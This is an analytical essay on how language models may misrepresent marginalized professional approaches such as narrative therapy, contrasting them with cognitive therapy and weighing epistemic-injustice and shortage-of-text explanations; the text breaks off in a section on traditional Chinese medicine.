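# Whether language models can faithfully represent marginalized professional knowledge

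## What marginalized professional knowledge is and how a model can misrepresent it

Marginalized professional knowledge is the concepts, reasoning and methods of a practitioner or community approach that has low institutional standing, little text in circulation, or both. Examples include narrative therapy, a form of counselling that Michael White and David Epston developed in Australia and New Zealand; Tibetan medicine; and neurodiversity-affirming autism support, which treats autism as human variation. These approaches have trained practitioners, methods that take time to learn, and colleagues who can recognise bad work. However, they are not the dominant frame in their fields, meaning the set of concepts and aims that most texts and institutions in a field take for granted. The dominant frame in the treatment of depression is cognitive therapy, which works on the accuracy of a patient's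 beliefs and is now the most widely practised psychosocial treatment for the condition, according to *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* (Beck, Rush and colleagues, 2024).

A therapy's standing depends on the field. *Michael White's Narrative Therapy* (Carr, 1998) reports that narrative approaches had become central to family therapy. Beck and colleagues, writing for people who treat depression, mention narrative therapies as a contrast to cognitive therapy.

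Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will describe any of these approaches on request. They will also try to work within one, for instance by writing a narrative therapist's next question to a client. The answer may use the approach's terms but still follow the dominant frame's reasoning.

### Rare, discounted and failed approaches

An approach may be hard to find because few people practise it, because institutions discount it, or because someone tested it and it failed. These reasons are easy to confuse, usually because people assume that a good approach would be more widely used.

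Professional knowledge can be rare and discounted without having failed any test, as cognitive therapy was when Aaron Beck developed it. His psychoanalytic colleagues disdained it and nearly everyone else was indifferent, as The American Scholar's *The Doctor Is IN* recounts. Beck's evidence went against the dominant psychoanalytic theory, which held that depression is unconscious anger turned inward. He looked for this hostility in his patients' dreams and free associations and found less hostile content than in those of people without depression. His patients also didn't seem to have an unconscious need to fail, since they worked harder after they succeeded.

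This account comes from the side that prevailed, and Beck and colleagues have an obvious interest in it. It also covers only one claim about the cause of depression, which is a small part of what psychoanalysts do. "Failed" means that a particular claim did not pass a particular test. An approach that nobody has tested has not failed in this sense, even though treatment guidelines will leave out both kinds. Calling an approach marginalized describes its standing or how much text about it is available, and leaves open whether it works.

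### Where a model's account of an approach comes from

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that this objective favours common patterns over rare ones, apart from any bias in the text.

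Suppose that 100 training passages contain a client who calls himself a failure. In 95 of them the therapist next asks about evidence, and in five the therapist asks when Failure had less of a hold on him. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will generate a question about evidence 95% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, it will generate that question every time. An instruction to answer as a narrative therapist changes the odds because it makes a different set of passages relevant. The size of the change depends partly on coverage, which is how much of an approach's knowledge appears in the training text or in the sources a model retrieves.

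The next stage is post-training. In its best-known form, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Sourati and colleagues report that this makes models more coherent and better at following instructions, but reduces variety of style and expression. Their evidence covers how models write, not whether this training also narrows therapeutic reasoning. It might, because raters who have never encountered narrative therapy may well reward whatever looks to them like good therapy.

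Developers can also post-train models on specialised examples. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, lists two systems trained on large sets of synthetic dialogues based on the principles of cognitive behavioural therapy. It also lists a corpus for spiritual counselling based on the Bhagavad Gita, so this kind of training can serve a minority approach when someone assembles the material.

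Retrieval adds information when the model is used, without changing the model itself. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the user's question. In *coTherapist* (2026), a system for mental health professionals, retrieval supplies the exact text of treatment protocols, while further training sets the tone. Retrieval could likewise supply Epston's own list of questions to a model whose pretraining data contained few of them. But the client will eventually say something the list does not cover, and the model must then rely on its earlier training. If the collection contains nothing on narrative therapy, the search will return passages on other subjects.

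### Omission, internal mistakes and fallback

The simplest way to misrepresent an approach is to leave it out. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, collected 280 travel recommendations from a language model and found no city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa, or in five other regions. They also describe erasure by simplification, which reduces a rich culture to a one-dimensional picture. Summarizing narrative therapy as "giving your problem a name" would simplify professional knowledge in the same way.

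A low count alone does not establish omission. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen models fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases and a menu of ten therapeutic frameworks for interpreting them. The models declared narrative therapy as their framework in 69 of 7,064 answers (1.0%), and nine models never chose it. They chose CBT even less often, in 36 answers, though one might expect it to take narrative therapy's place. The most common choices were body-based trauma therapy, at 24.9%, and psychodynamic therapy, the descendant of psychoanalysis, at 18.7%.

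Vega-Barbas and colleagues warn that these shares reflect their cases as much as the models. The figures also record only the framework named in each answer, which may differ from the one used in its reasoning. Calling the 1.0% an erasure requires some idea of what a better set of answers would look like. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as de-emphasis relative to an alternative that does less to reproduce an unjust or otherwise undesirable pattern. The count does not show how often a competent clinician would have chosen narrative therapy for these clients.

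A model can also adopt narrative therapy but apply it wrongly. For example, it might find a moment when the client stood up to the problem and congratulate him. In *Framework for a White/Epston Type Interview*, Roth and Epston want the therapist to ask throughout whether the client himself sees such a development as good, so that the therapist's preferences do not overtake his. A narrative supervisor would therefore correct the congratulation by narrative therapy's own standards.

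In fallback, a model asked to work within another approach reasons from the dominant frame instead, often while keeping that approach's terms. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' knowledge of Tibetan medicine, separates fallback from mistakes made within that system by offering some wrong answers that misuse Tibetan concepts and others that come from a different medical system.

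Openly blending two traditions is a different case. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that combines techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy with Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands a person through relations with others. The title names both, so a user can know what the system offers.

### A worked example: "I am a failure"

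When a client says "I am a failure", a narrative therapist thinks the client has equated themselves with a problem, and begins by separating the two. White and Epston call this externalizing in *Narrative Means to Therapeutic Ends* (1990). The therapist encourages people to treat an oppressive problem as a thing, and sometimes as a character, outside themselves. Dulwich Centre's *Externalising* repeats White's slogan, "The person is not the problem, the problem is the problem".

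So the therapist speaks of Failure as something that has got into the client's life. Following the sequence that Roth and Epston set out, she takes her time asking what it has done to his work, his friendships and his plans. She then asks when Failure had less influence, or when he defied it. If he finds such a moment, she asks how he managed it, what it tells him about himself, and which of the people who know him would be least surprised by it.

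White's *Addressing Personal Failure* connects the spread of personal failure to a modern form of power. In *Exposing the feeling of "not good enough"*, Arora (2026) explains White's idea that people measure themselves against norms they take for truths and inevitably fall short. She opens by asking, "What is this sense of failure in relation to?"

When a patient says "I didn't get the job; I'm a loser," a cognitive therapist hears a belief that is probably inaccurate. Beck and colleagues list this statement as an example of a thinking error in which someone infers a fixed trait from a few events. The therapist and patient look at the evidence for and against the belief, consider other explanations, and then test it outside the session. A patient who believes she is incompetent might write down the steps a competent person would take and try them before the next appointment. Beck and colleagues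 call this collaborative empiricism, and they are clear that the therapist should not debate the patient.

Suppose someone asks a model to respond as a narrative therapist, and it writes: "It sounds as if Failure has been around a lot lately. What does Failure tell you about yourself? What evidence is there that what it tells you is true?"

A narrative therapist could have written the first two sentences, but the third follows Beck's method. It treats Failure as a source of claims for the client to check, so the conversation will now turn to the lost job and whether the label fits. Carr writes that White's method has "no room" for the question "From an objective viewpoint, what happened?", because the therapist explores viewpoints and does not try to establish a single truth. A narrative therapist would instead have asked where the standard came from, or what the client has managed to do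 in spite of Failure.

Beck and colleagues describe the same difference from the perspective of cognitive therapy. Cognitive therapy assumes an objective reality, they write, whereas narrative therapies let patients adopt any personal "story" that suits them. Carr, who is more sympathetic to narrative therapy, writes that the new story typically fits the person's lived experience and does not contradict significant parts of it, a restriction that Beck and colleagues leave out. A model that learned about narrative therapy mainly from its rivals' textbooks would have learned the version without this restriction. The amount of text that mentions an approach is therefore a poor measure of coverage.

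Cognitive and narrative therapy are most alike when the therapist asks about a time when things were different. If the client remembers finishing a difficult project, the cognitive therapist treats the memory as evidence against the belief. The narrative therapist treats it as the start of another story, and the remembered event need not be a success. Arora's client was a young woman in New Delhi who had come to therapy labeled a sex addict and took up sex work during the therapy. Arora at first saw this as a failure of the therapy and used talk of safety to make her reconsider. She then returned to White's scheme and asked what the decision meant to the client, who described it as a refusal of the shame that others had put on her. Weighing the evidence for and against "something is wrong with me" would not have led to these questions, though a reader may still think that the worry about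 safety was the sounder response. Arora's first reaction suggests that trained people also fall back on familiar responses.

Combining the methods is also acceptable. Carr notes that clinicians had already brought narrative ideas into mainstream mental health practice, and "externalize, then test" may be good therapy. The model's mistake is presenting the combination as narrative therapy to someone who asked for narrative therapy.

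### Why fallback is hard to notice

An outsider can detect an omission by searching for the approach's name, and can catch many internal mistakes by comparing the answer with a handbook. Both checks tend to miss fallback, because the vocabulary is right and the rest of the answer is competent by standards the outsider already holds. Most educated people see "What is the evidence?" as the reasonable thing to ask, not as the mark of one school of therapy, which is what it means for a frame to be dominant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that substitutions become harder to detect when two systems look alike on the surface. A reader has to know which question should have come third to see the problem in the answer about Failure.

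A faithful representation of an approach is an account or performance whose reasoning, and not only its vocabulary, competent practitioners would recognise as theirs. Performance is included because a model might describe externalizing correctly but fail to sustain it through a conversation. Faithfulness does not require agreement, so someone can give a faithful account of the theory that depression is anger turned inward and think the theory false.

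### Five views and what divides them

There are five main views of why models fail in this way and what anyone should do about it.

- The failure is an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers, and may include hermeneutical injustice, where others understand a group's experience poorly because the group had no part in making the shared concepts.
- The failure is a shortage of text, and better coverage would repair most of it.
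- Models should follow the weight of evidence, so an answer that leans towards the better-tested approach is often the right answer.
- Practitioners and communities must hold the knowledge themselves and decide whether, and on what terms, it enters a model.
- Pluralistic alignment, which means training or prompting a model to serve many reasonable perspectives instead of one averaged perspective, can restore minority approaches.

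Some of the disagreement is about facts. A model that falls back on the dominant approach may never have learned the marginalized one, or it may have learned it and still not use it. Training on more text about the marginalized approach should help in the first case but may do little in the second, where it makes more sense to change post-training. It is also unclear whether instructions or a purpose-built system can get a model to carry out a minority practice and not just use its terms.

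Other disagreements would remain even if researchers settled all of this. One is what a model should do when a client asks for narrative therapy but the dominant approach has better evidence behind it. The model could provide narrative therapy, perhaps with a plain statement of the evidence, or recommend another approach. Another is who should decide whether an answer is faithful, since the practitioners best placed to judge also have a stake in the verdict.

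## The view that the failure is an epistemic injustice

When a model answers a request for narrative therapy with a cognitive therapist's question, the user gets a wrong answer. People who hold the first of the five views think this failure also does someone an injustice. They rely on philosophical work on how people can suffer injustice as knowers, people who have knowledge, pass it on and use it to make sense of their lives. Philosophers developed most of this theory before chatbots existed, with human hearers in mind, such as juries, police officers, employers and officials.

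### Fricker's two injustices

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named epistemic injustice in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. Black feminist scholars had explored similar ideas earlier, as Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed point out in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024). But most work since Fricker's book starts from her division of epistemic injustice into two kinds.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice lowers the credibility that a hearer gives a speaker. One of Fricker's examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. In *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016), she also applies the idea to opinions and suggestions, and even to questions that a hearer ignores.

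Hermeneutical injustice concerns concepts rather than credibility. *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* (Clanchy 2026) retells Fricker's main example. In 1974 Carmita Wood was an administrative assistant in the physics department at Cornell, where a professor would not keep his hands off her. She resigned and applied for unemployment benefits, but could tell the official only that her reasons were "personal", and he rejected her claim. Wood then went to a feminist group for help. At one of its meetings the members came up with the term "sexual harassment", but too late for her claim.

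Fricker's explanation is that women had too little part in journalism, politics, law and academia, which produce and spread many of the concepts a society shares. She calls this hermeneutical marginalization. A marginalized group has less than a fair chance to contribute to the common pool of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. Testimonial injustice makes this worse, because hearers who discount a group's reports also keep its ideas out of the pool.

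Wood's case is a poor match for fallback because she needed a concept that nobody had yet named, whereas White and Epston published theirs, externalizing, in 1990. A model may define externalizing correctly and still answer the next question wrongly.

### Concepts that exist but that outsiders do not use

Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, argued that Fricker's book had left out a type of injustice, which she called wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Here marginalized people already have the concepts they need, but dominant knowers do not learn to use them. Pohlhaus begins with two ways knowing is social. Knowers are situated, so their social position affects what they have reason to notice. They are also interdependent, since nobody makes all of their own concepts. A person in a dominant position can therefore get by without the concepts others developed, and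 can refuse them when offered. Kim Q. Hall's chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus, 2017) describes this refusal as a problem in addition to any missing concept.

In the same year as Pohlhaus, Kristie Dotson described what happens to the speaker and called it contributory injustice. Clanchy explains that it differs from hermeneutical injustice because the speaker understands the situation, using fitting concepts from their own marginalized group. The hearer either does not know those concepts or uses them differently. The cause is the hearer's wilful ignorance rather than the group's exclusion from making the shared concepts.

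The words "uses them differently" matter most for language models. Clanchy distinguishes between whether a concept is available and whether it fits. A concept is available when both speaker and hearer are familiar with it. Whether it fits depends on the inferences the hearer is likely to draw, an idea Clanchy takes from the philosopher Rachel Fraser. If Wood had said that the professor flirted with her excessively, the official would have understood every word but probably would not have concluded that she had suffered a serious wrong.

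This exactly describes the worked example about failure. The model had the concept of an externalized problem available, but its question about evidence reflected the inference a cognitive therapist would draw from that concept.

Fricker replied in 2016 that her original account already had room for such cases. She places Wood at one end of a range and "midway" cases in the middle, where a community has well-developed concepts but cannot get them across to outsiders. Her example comes from Mike and Trevor Phillips's history of Caribbean immigration to Britain. White Britons thought about whether the country would accept or reject the newcomers. The immigrants regarded themselves as British citizens already, so acceptance was not Britain's to give or withhold. A sympathetic white Briton who said that the country should accept its new citizens would have been right to call them citizens but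 would still have treated their acceptance as Britain's decision.

In *Hermeneutical injustice and polyphonic contextualism* (Medina, 2012), José Medina argues that several interpretive communities coexist in a society, so it is a mistake to describe a gap as if it were the same for everyone. In later work he adds the idea of epistemic friction, the resistance people meet when their way of seeing things conflicts with someone else's. Friction is uncomfortable but useful, because it shows people the limits of their perspective. People who seldom meet it can become ignorant of their own ignorance, which Medina calls meta-blindness. A reader who finds nothing odd in the model's answer about Failure is in roughly this position.

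These philosophers disagree about blame. In Pohlhaus's wilful ignorance and Dotson's contributory injustice, the hearer is at fault. Fricker thinks the uncomprehending hearer in a hermeneutical injustice is normally not to blame, and calls the injustice "a purely structural phenomenon with no individual perpetrator". Pohlhaus and Dotson describe the form of fallback better, since the concepts exist and go unused, but Fricker's account of blame is easier to apply to software.

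### Three arguments about language models

Kay and colleagues use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a system erases or misportrays marginalized groups because it lacks cultural and contextual understanding.

1. People understand one another's experiences through shared concepts, and dominant groups have shaped these concepts more than others have.
2. Generative models now produce portrayals and interpretations of people, but lack the embodied and cultural knowledge that people gain by living.
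3. The models therefore reproduce dominant narratives and distort experiences outside them, and neither developers' safety checks nor the people who rate answers catch the distortion.
4. This keeps the shared concepts inadequate, so it is a hermeneutical injustice.

Their example is a set of group selfies that the image generator Midjourney produced of people from various periods, including Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors. Nearly everyone had the same broad American smile. This is a good visual equivalent of fallback, because the costumes were right but the expressions were not. It is weak evidence, though. It comes from one blogger's discussion of a slideshow in 2023, and it does not show how often this happens or whether language models do something similar with a profession's reasoning.

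The second premise is the more doubtful one for professional knowledge. Kay and colleagues trace the problem to the "inherent limitations of current technology". Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, presents the same concept as a result of missing training data, which would be much easier to fix. Therapists learn much of their method from books and transcripts. Someone who has read White and Epston carefully can ask when Failure had less of a hold on the client, without having lived in any particular culture. Some of the skill is surely tacit, but we need to test how much of it a model can learn from text.

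Mollema adds his own concept, "generative hermeneutical erasure". He argues that language models automate "epistemicide", Boaventura de Sousa Santos's term for the destruction of other ways of knowing.

1. Communities make sense of experience with concepts of their own, some of them so basic that other beliefs and questions depend on them.
2. Language models explain things by default in the statistically dominant concepts, even when they can define the others.
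3. Their answers look objective, and people increasingly turn to them to learn and to ask questions.
4. The rarer concepts therefore fall out of use, which wrongs the communities in their capacity to make sense of things together.

The second premise comes close to describing fallback. Mollema supports it with concepts that the Akan people use to explain daily life, such as *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" None of the answers used the Akan concepts. Mollema cares whether a model explains anything with these concepts, and he considers its ability to define them beside the point.

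That is the right thing to look for, but the test does not show fallback. None of the four questions asked for an Akan explanation, so the answers show only what ChatGPT does by default, not what it does when instructed. Mollema also says that a model need not answer along Akan lines by default, so it is unclear what he would count as a good answer. The last step is a forecast, since Mollema does not measure whether what Akan speakers say or believe has changed, and he calls the Akan example hypothetical.

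Mollema does answer one objection well, which is that there may seem to be little to erase because marginalized and dominant groups share much of their everyday knowledge. Both, for example, will take an umbrella when it looks like rain. He replies that erasure concerns the differences, and this also applies to therapies. Narrative and cognitive therapists both listen, ask questions and want the client's life to go better, so a model can get all of this right and still lose what distinguishes narrative therapy.

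Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, builds on Medina and is more concerned with conversation than with content.

1. People discover gaps in their shared concepts when they misunderstand each other or disagree.
2. Language models smooth these moments over. Where a person might say "I don't know" or ask what the speaker meant, a model tends to give a confident answer based on the dominant interpretation.
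3. As people do more of their reading and writing through models, they run into fewer such difficulties.
4. The gaps therefore go unnoticed, and the people whose experiences fall into them stay marginalized.

Ramsoomair doubts that more diverse data would be enough, because a gap in the shared concepts will not appear in the data. This argument is persuasive for Carmita Wood's case in 1974, but much less so for narrative therapy or Tibetan medicine, whose concepts are in print. The second premise also describes behavior that developers can change by training a model to ask what a user means.

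The point about friction still applies. A narrative therapist reading the answer about Failure would object to the third sentence, and the user would then know there was something to disagree about. A user alone with the model sees only a fluent, kindly paragraph. Ramsoomair proposes teaching people to question what AI systems produce, and she cites Tiera Tanksley's work with Black students who learned to spot racial bias in tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. Those students could compare the output with their own experience, but most people who ask for a narrative therapist's question have no experience of narrative therapy.

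### The objection that a model has no prejudice and no will

Prejudice, refusal and wilful ignorance are human faults. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, and accusing it of injustice seems as odd as accusing an out-of-date map. Mollema himself denies that AI systems have intentions.

On Fricker's account, an epistemic injustice can occur even when the hearer is not at fault. The official who turned down Carmita Wood's claim may have had nothing against her. He lacked the concept of sexual harassment because women had been unable to contribute to the shared stock of concepts on equal terms. Wood would have been no better off if software had processed her claim with the same concepts. The injustice lies in the arrangement that produced the misunderstanding, and a model can be part of such an arrangement without having a will.

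Someone who wants to use Pohlhaus's or Dotson's terms cannot give this reply, because those terms require a person who refuses. Kay and colleagues look for that person among the creators and overseers of AI systems, who may leave a misreading in place even after being shown the evidence. To establish wilfulness, we would have to investigate whether practitioners reported the failure, whether the developer understood the report, and whether the developer could have fixed the problem at a reasonable cost. None of the three arguments contains evidence that a developer behaved badly by this standard in handling a professional approach. An individual rater who preferred the question about evidence because it looked like good therapy would deserve little or no blame.

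Without evidence of a refusal, fallback is at most one of Fricker's midway cases. "Contributory injustice" is a more serious accusation, and so far no one has been identified who could be accused of it.

### The objection that therapists are not an oppressed group

Kay and colleagues tie epistemic injustice to prejudice against people's identities, but narrative therapists chose their school and can leave it. Many also have degrees, professional registration and paying clients, so comparing their position with Tom Robinson's may seem tasteless.

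Fricker's theory does not strictly require an oppressed identity. Her cases range from Wood to Joe, the main character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who is being stalked by a religious fanatic. Joe is an educated, white, middle-class man who understands exactly what is happening to him and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police form has no box for it. Fricker counts this as a hermeneutical injustice, though a minimal and "incidental" one.

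If Joe counts as a victim of epistemic injustice, a school of therapists could too. But the charge would then apply so widely that it would carry less weight. Aaron Beck might have made it when psychoanalysts disdained his early work, and so might almost any specialist whom an official has failed to understand.

*A Tale of Two Injustices* (Davis, 2021) offers a better way to sort the cases. Davis observes that academic philosophy lacks diversity both in its practitioners' social identities and in the kinds of discourse they engage in. A marginalized profession's discourse is underrepresented by definition, but whether the social identities behind it are also underrepresented depends on who developed the approach. Autistic people contributed much of the thinking behind neurodiversity-affirming practice, and Tibetan medicine belongs to a people with little influence over what most medical schools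 teach. The case is weaker for narrative therapy, which two established therapists developed and which became central to family therapy, so the objection largely succeeds for narrative therapists as a group.

Professional gatekeeping does not settle whether the failure is an epistemic injustice either. Mollema describes how prestigious academics, selected journals and mainstream schools of research control what marginal perspectives can contribute. He calls this epistemic domination, but he accepts Keith Harris's view that such control need not be bad when it benefits the people under it, as parents' control of what a child learns often does. A journal that rejects a useless treatment exercises this kind of control, and patients benefit.

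### The objection that a poor description is only a mistake

Models make mistakes about cricket and tax law without doing anyone an injustice, so a mistake about narrative therapy needs some further feature to count as one. Clanchy's definition of hermeneutical injustice supplies that feature. Under this definition, a person has an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone else, and that interest goes unmet because the available concepts fit badly, at least partly as a result of hermeneutical marginalization. The unmet interest is a harm, and it is an injustice because the marginalization makes it unfair.

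Suppose a student, out of curiosity, asks a model what a narrative therapist would ask next and gets the question about evidence. The student now believes something false, but no narrative therapist had much at stake in the exchange.

Suppose a health official uses a model to summarize funding applications. A narrative therapy clinic describes its externalizing conversations, which the model summarizes as helping clients test negative beliefs about themselves. The official concludes that the clinic duplicates an existing cognitive therapy service and rejects its application, which clearly harms the clinic. Clanchy calls an arrangement like this hermeneutical gatekeeping, because the clinic can get the funding it needs only by first making itself intelligible to the official who controls that funding.

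Whether the harm is unfair depends on why the model misread the application. If narrative therapists never had a fair chance to contribute to the journals, guidelines and training courses that would have made their terms familiar, the clinic can reasonably claim an epistemic injustice. If they had the chance but published little, or if other clinicians fairly tested their methods and found them useless, the clinic was harmed but did not suffer this injustice. The model's answer does not reveal whether the approach is rare, discounted or failed.

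Clanchy suggests removing the gate or finding a way around it, rather than only improving everyone's concepts. For example, the official could read the applications, or the clinic could look for another funder. Fricker adds that a marginalized group may sometimes prefer to keep its concepts local, which matters to those who want communities to control what enters a model.

### Practitioners and the people they serve

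Philosophers writing about health care have mostly worried about patients. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014) that ill people are vulnerable to both of Fricker's injustices. In their argument, the hearer who gets things wrong is usually the practitioner, who may assume that a patient is confused or emotional and discount what the patient reports. Much of the experience of illness is also hard to express in terms that other people understand. Carel and Kidd partly blame the privileged position of health professionals and institutions, which favour some ways of giving an account over others.

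Marginalized practitioners may have low standing in their profession and still have a great deal of power over a client, which complicates any claim made on their behalf. Arora's first reaction to her client's sex work nearly replaced the client's understanding of it with the therapist's, even though no language model was involved.

In *Neurodiversity, epistemic injustice, and the good human life* (2022), Robert Chapman and Carel argue that prevailing assumptions make it hard to recognise someone as both autistic and flourishing. A person who is visibly doing well may not seem really autistic, so it is hard to get accounts of good autistic lives taken seriously, though neurodiversity-affirming practitioners depend on them.

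A school might ask a model for a neurodiversity-affirming support plan and get one that contains warm language about respecting difference but also a weekly target for eye contact. The plan misrepresents the approach of neurodiversity-affirming practitioners, who have reason to complain. But the child has to meet the target, and the child and parents may never learn that an affirming plan would have left it out. This wrongs both the practitioners and the child, and the child more seriously.

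The client who asked for narrative therapy loses something different, the questions that might have led him to ask where his standard of success came from. He had gone looking for that way of understanding his life. He may have a complaint even if narrative therapists, whose school is fairly well established, do not. People can also suffer when no school of therapy is involved. Mollema reports an argument by De Proost and Pozzi that chatbots used in psychotherapy reflect the dominant worldviews in their training data, so people with unusual experiences have the added burden of not seeing those experiences reflected in the replies.

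The interests of practitioners and clients can also conflict. A model might perfectly represent an approach that misdescribes the people it is supposed to help. Those clients would then have the complaint that Carel and Kidd describe, even though the practitioners would have none.

### Predictions that a plain account of error does not make

One plain explanation of error is that a model does badly where it has seen few good examples and improves when it sees more. This explanation predicts that mistakes will lean towards the dominant approach, because most of the examples come from it. Finding that models drift from narrative therapy to cognitive therapy, and seldom the other way, would therefore not show that injustice contributed to the drift.

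A fairer test would compare two little-known approaches with similar amounts of text about them, one from a prestigious hospital and the other from a community that institutions have ignored. Researchers could ask a model to work within each and see how often it falls back on mainstream practice. If scarcity of text is the whole explanation, the model should do so about equally often for both. If the community's standing matters too, the model should do so more often for the ignored approach, because outsiders wrote more of the text about it and raters are less likely to recognise when the model gets it right.

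The injustice view also makes a prediction about how readers treat experts' corrections of a model. Kay and colleagues argue that testimonial injustice involving an algorithm requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility, so that they believe its output over the person it contradicts. Suppose a narrative therapist corrects a model's account of narrative therapy, a cognitive therapist corrects its account of cognitive therapy, and the two corrections are equally sound. The injustice view predicts that readers will side with the model more often against the narrative therapist. This experiment would be cheap to run and would test the people who use models as well as the models.

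The last prediction is about attempts to fix the problem. *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* describes Dotson's idea of epistemological resilience, in which a whole system of knowledge withstands contrary evidence or efforts to change it. Applied to models, this idea suggests that adding text about a marginalized approach will improve a model's definitions well before its reasoning, and that developers' usual tests will miss the difference because the people who write and score them share the dominant frame. If the problem were only a shortage of text, there would be no reason to expect the tests to miss it. However, a model could keep falling back on the dominant approach for an innocent reason. Raters may keep rewarding the question about evidence because they know that cognitive therapy has helped many people with depression.

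## The view that the failure is a shortage of text

A model may fall back on cognitive therapy simply because its training text contained a lot about cognitive therapy and very little about narrative therapy. On this view, fallback doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced or careless, and it should affect an obscure school of accountancy just as readily. Developers would also have a definite remedy, which is to find more text.

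### How a better-covered approach fills the gaps

All of a model's training text shapes the same internal numbers, called parameters, so cognitive therapy transcripts also affect what the model writes about narrative therapy. This is usually an advantage. A model whose training text includes only a few narrative therapy transcripts can still write kind, relevant and grammatical questions, because it has learned to do so from the rest of that text.

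It becomes a disadvantage where the two approaches differ. In the earlier example of the client who calls himself a failure, the evidence question outnumbers the narrative question by 19 to 1 in the training text. An instruction to answer as a narrative therapist should shift these odds, but the model has to learn from that text how far to shift them.

With plenty of narrative text, the model might learn to multiply the odds of the narrative question by 1,000, and the evidence question would then appear about 2% of the time. With only a handful of examples, it might learn a factor of ten. The odds would then be 19 to 10 in favor of the evidence question, which would still appear about 66% of the time. These factors are invented, and a real model works one token at a time, but the example shows that an instruction can have a large effect and still leave the evidence question more likely.

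The model retains narrative therapy's vocabulary because it takes fewer examples to learn than the therapist's sequence of questions. Almost any text on narrative therapy, including a paragraph in a textbook from a competing school, mentions externalizing and gives the problem a name. Only transcripts and detailed manuals show what the therapist asks next. Once the model has written "What does Failure tell you about yourself?", the conversation also resembles one in which a cognitive therapist has asked for a patient's thoughts. In most such conversations in the training text, the therapist then asks about evidence.

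Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe a general form of this error. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". To measure the effect, they trained small models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements. The statements in a pair shared most of their tokens but ended differently, and one kind appeared between two and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a rarer statement and counted how often they produced the more common ending.

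This error rate rose by about the same amount each time the ratio of the more common statement to the less common one grew tenfold. Errors also increased when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt and, more surprisingly, when the model was larger.

The models had seen the rarer statements in training, so "shortage" here means having less text than a competitor. A school of therapy could double its publications and gain little if its rivals did the same. The result about prompt length also suggests that fallback should get worse as a session goes on, since "answer as a narrative therapist" becomes a smaller part of the conversation. This is a guess from artificial data, but it would be easy to check.

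Zhang and colleagues also reduced the error without any new text. Their method hides parts of the prompt, measures how the model's predictions change, and then boosts the words that depended on the hidden part. It improved accuracy by 27.9% on their own test. The method could only have worked if the models had learned something from the rarer statements.

### What tests of rare facts have found

The best-known evidence that coverage matters comes from models that are now old. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents,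 and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

People given the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, which is good evidence that the documents had caused the correct answers. They estimate that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions from memory.

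Models have since become much better at recalling rare facts, mostly by getting bigger. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 downloadable models to see how accuracy varied with size. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, as it had in the earlier work. But newer models did no better on rare facts than older models of the same size, even though small new models can match large old ones on tests of reasoning. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill, but a model has to store individual facts, such as the year a contest began.

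One of Li's examples is Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer was right that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges, as we would expect if the training data contained little text about the contest. By April 2026, models from three companies could list real challenges from several years.

Professional knowledge includes both the facts and the skills that Li distinguishes. The dose of a herb is a fact that a model must store. Asking where a client's standard of success came from is closer to a skill, which a better model might learn from fewer examples. If so, narrative therapy could need much less text than Tibetan medicine does. Tests of rare facts cannot settle this. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that they typically assume one correct answer, so they do not show whether a model has also retained a different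 account of the same thing.

### An exam in traditional Chinese medicine

Traditional Chinese medicine has textbooks, hospitals and licensing exams in China, so it is hardly marginalized there. But most of its text is in Chinese, and a developer who trains mainly on English will collect little of it. If a shortage of text explains the failure, models trained on more Chinese text should do much better on it than other models of the same size.

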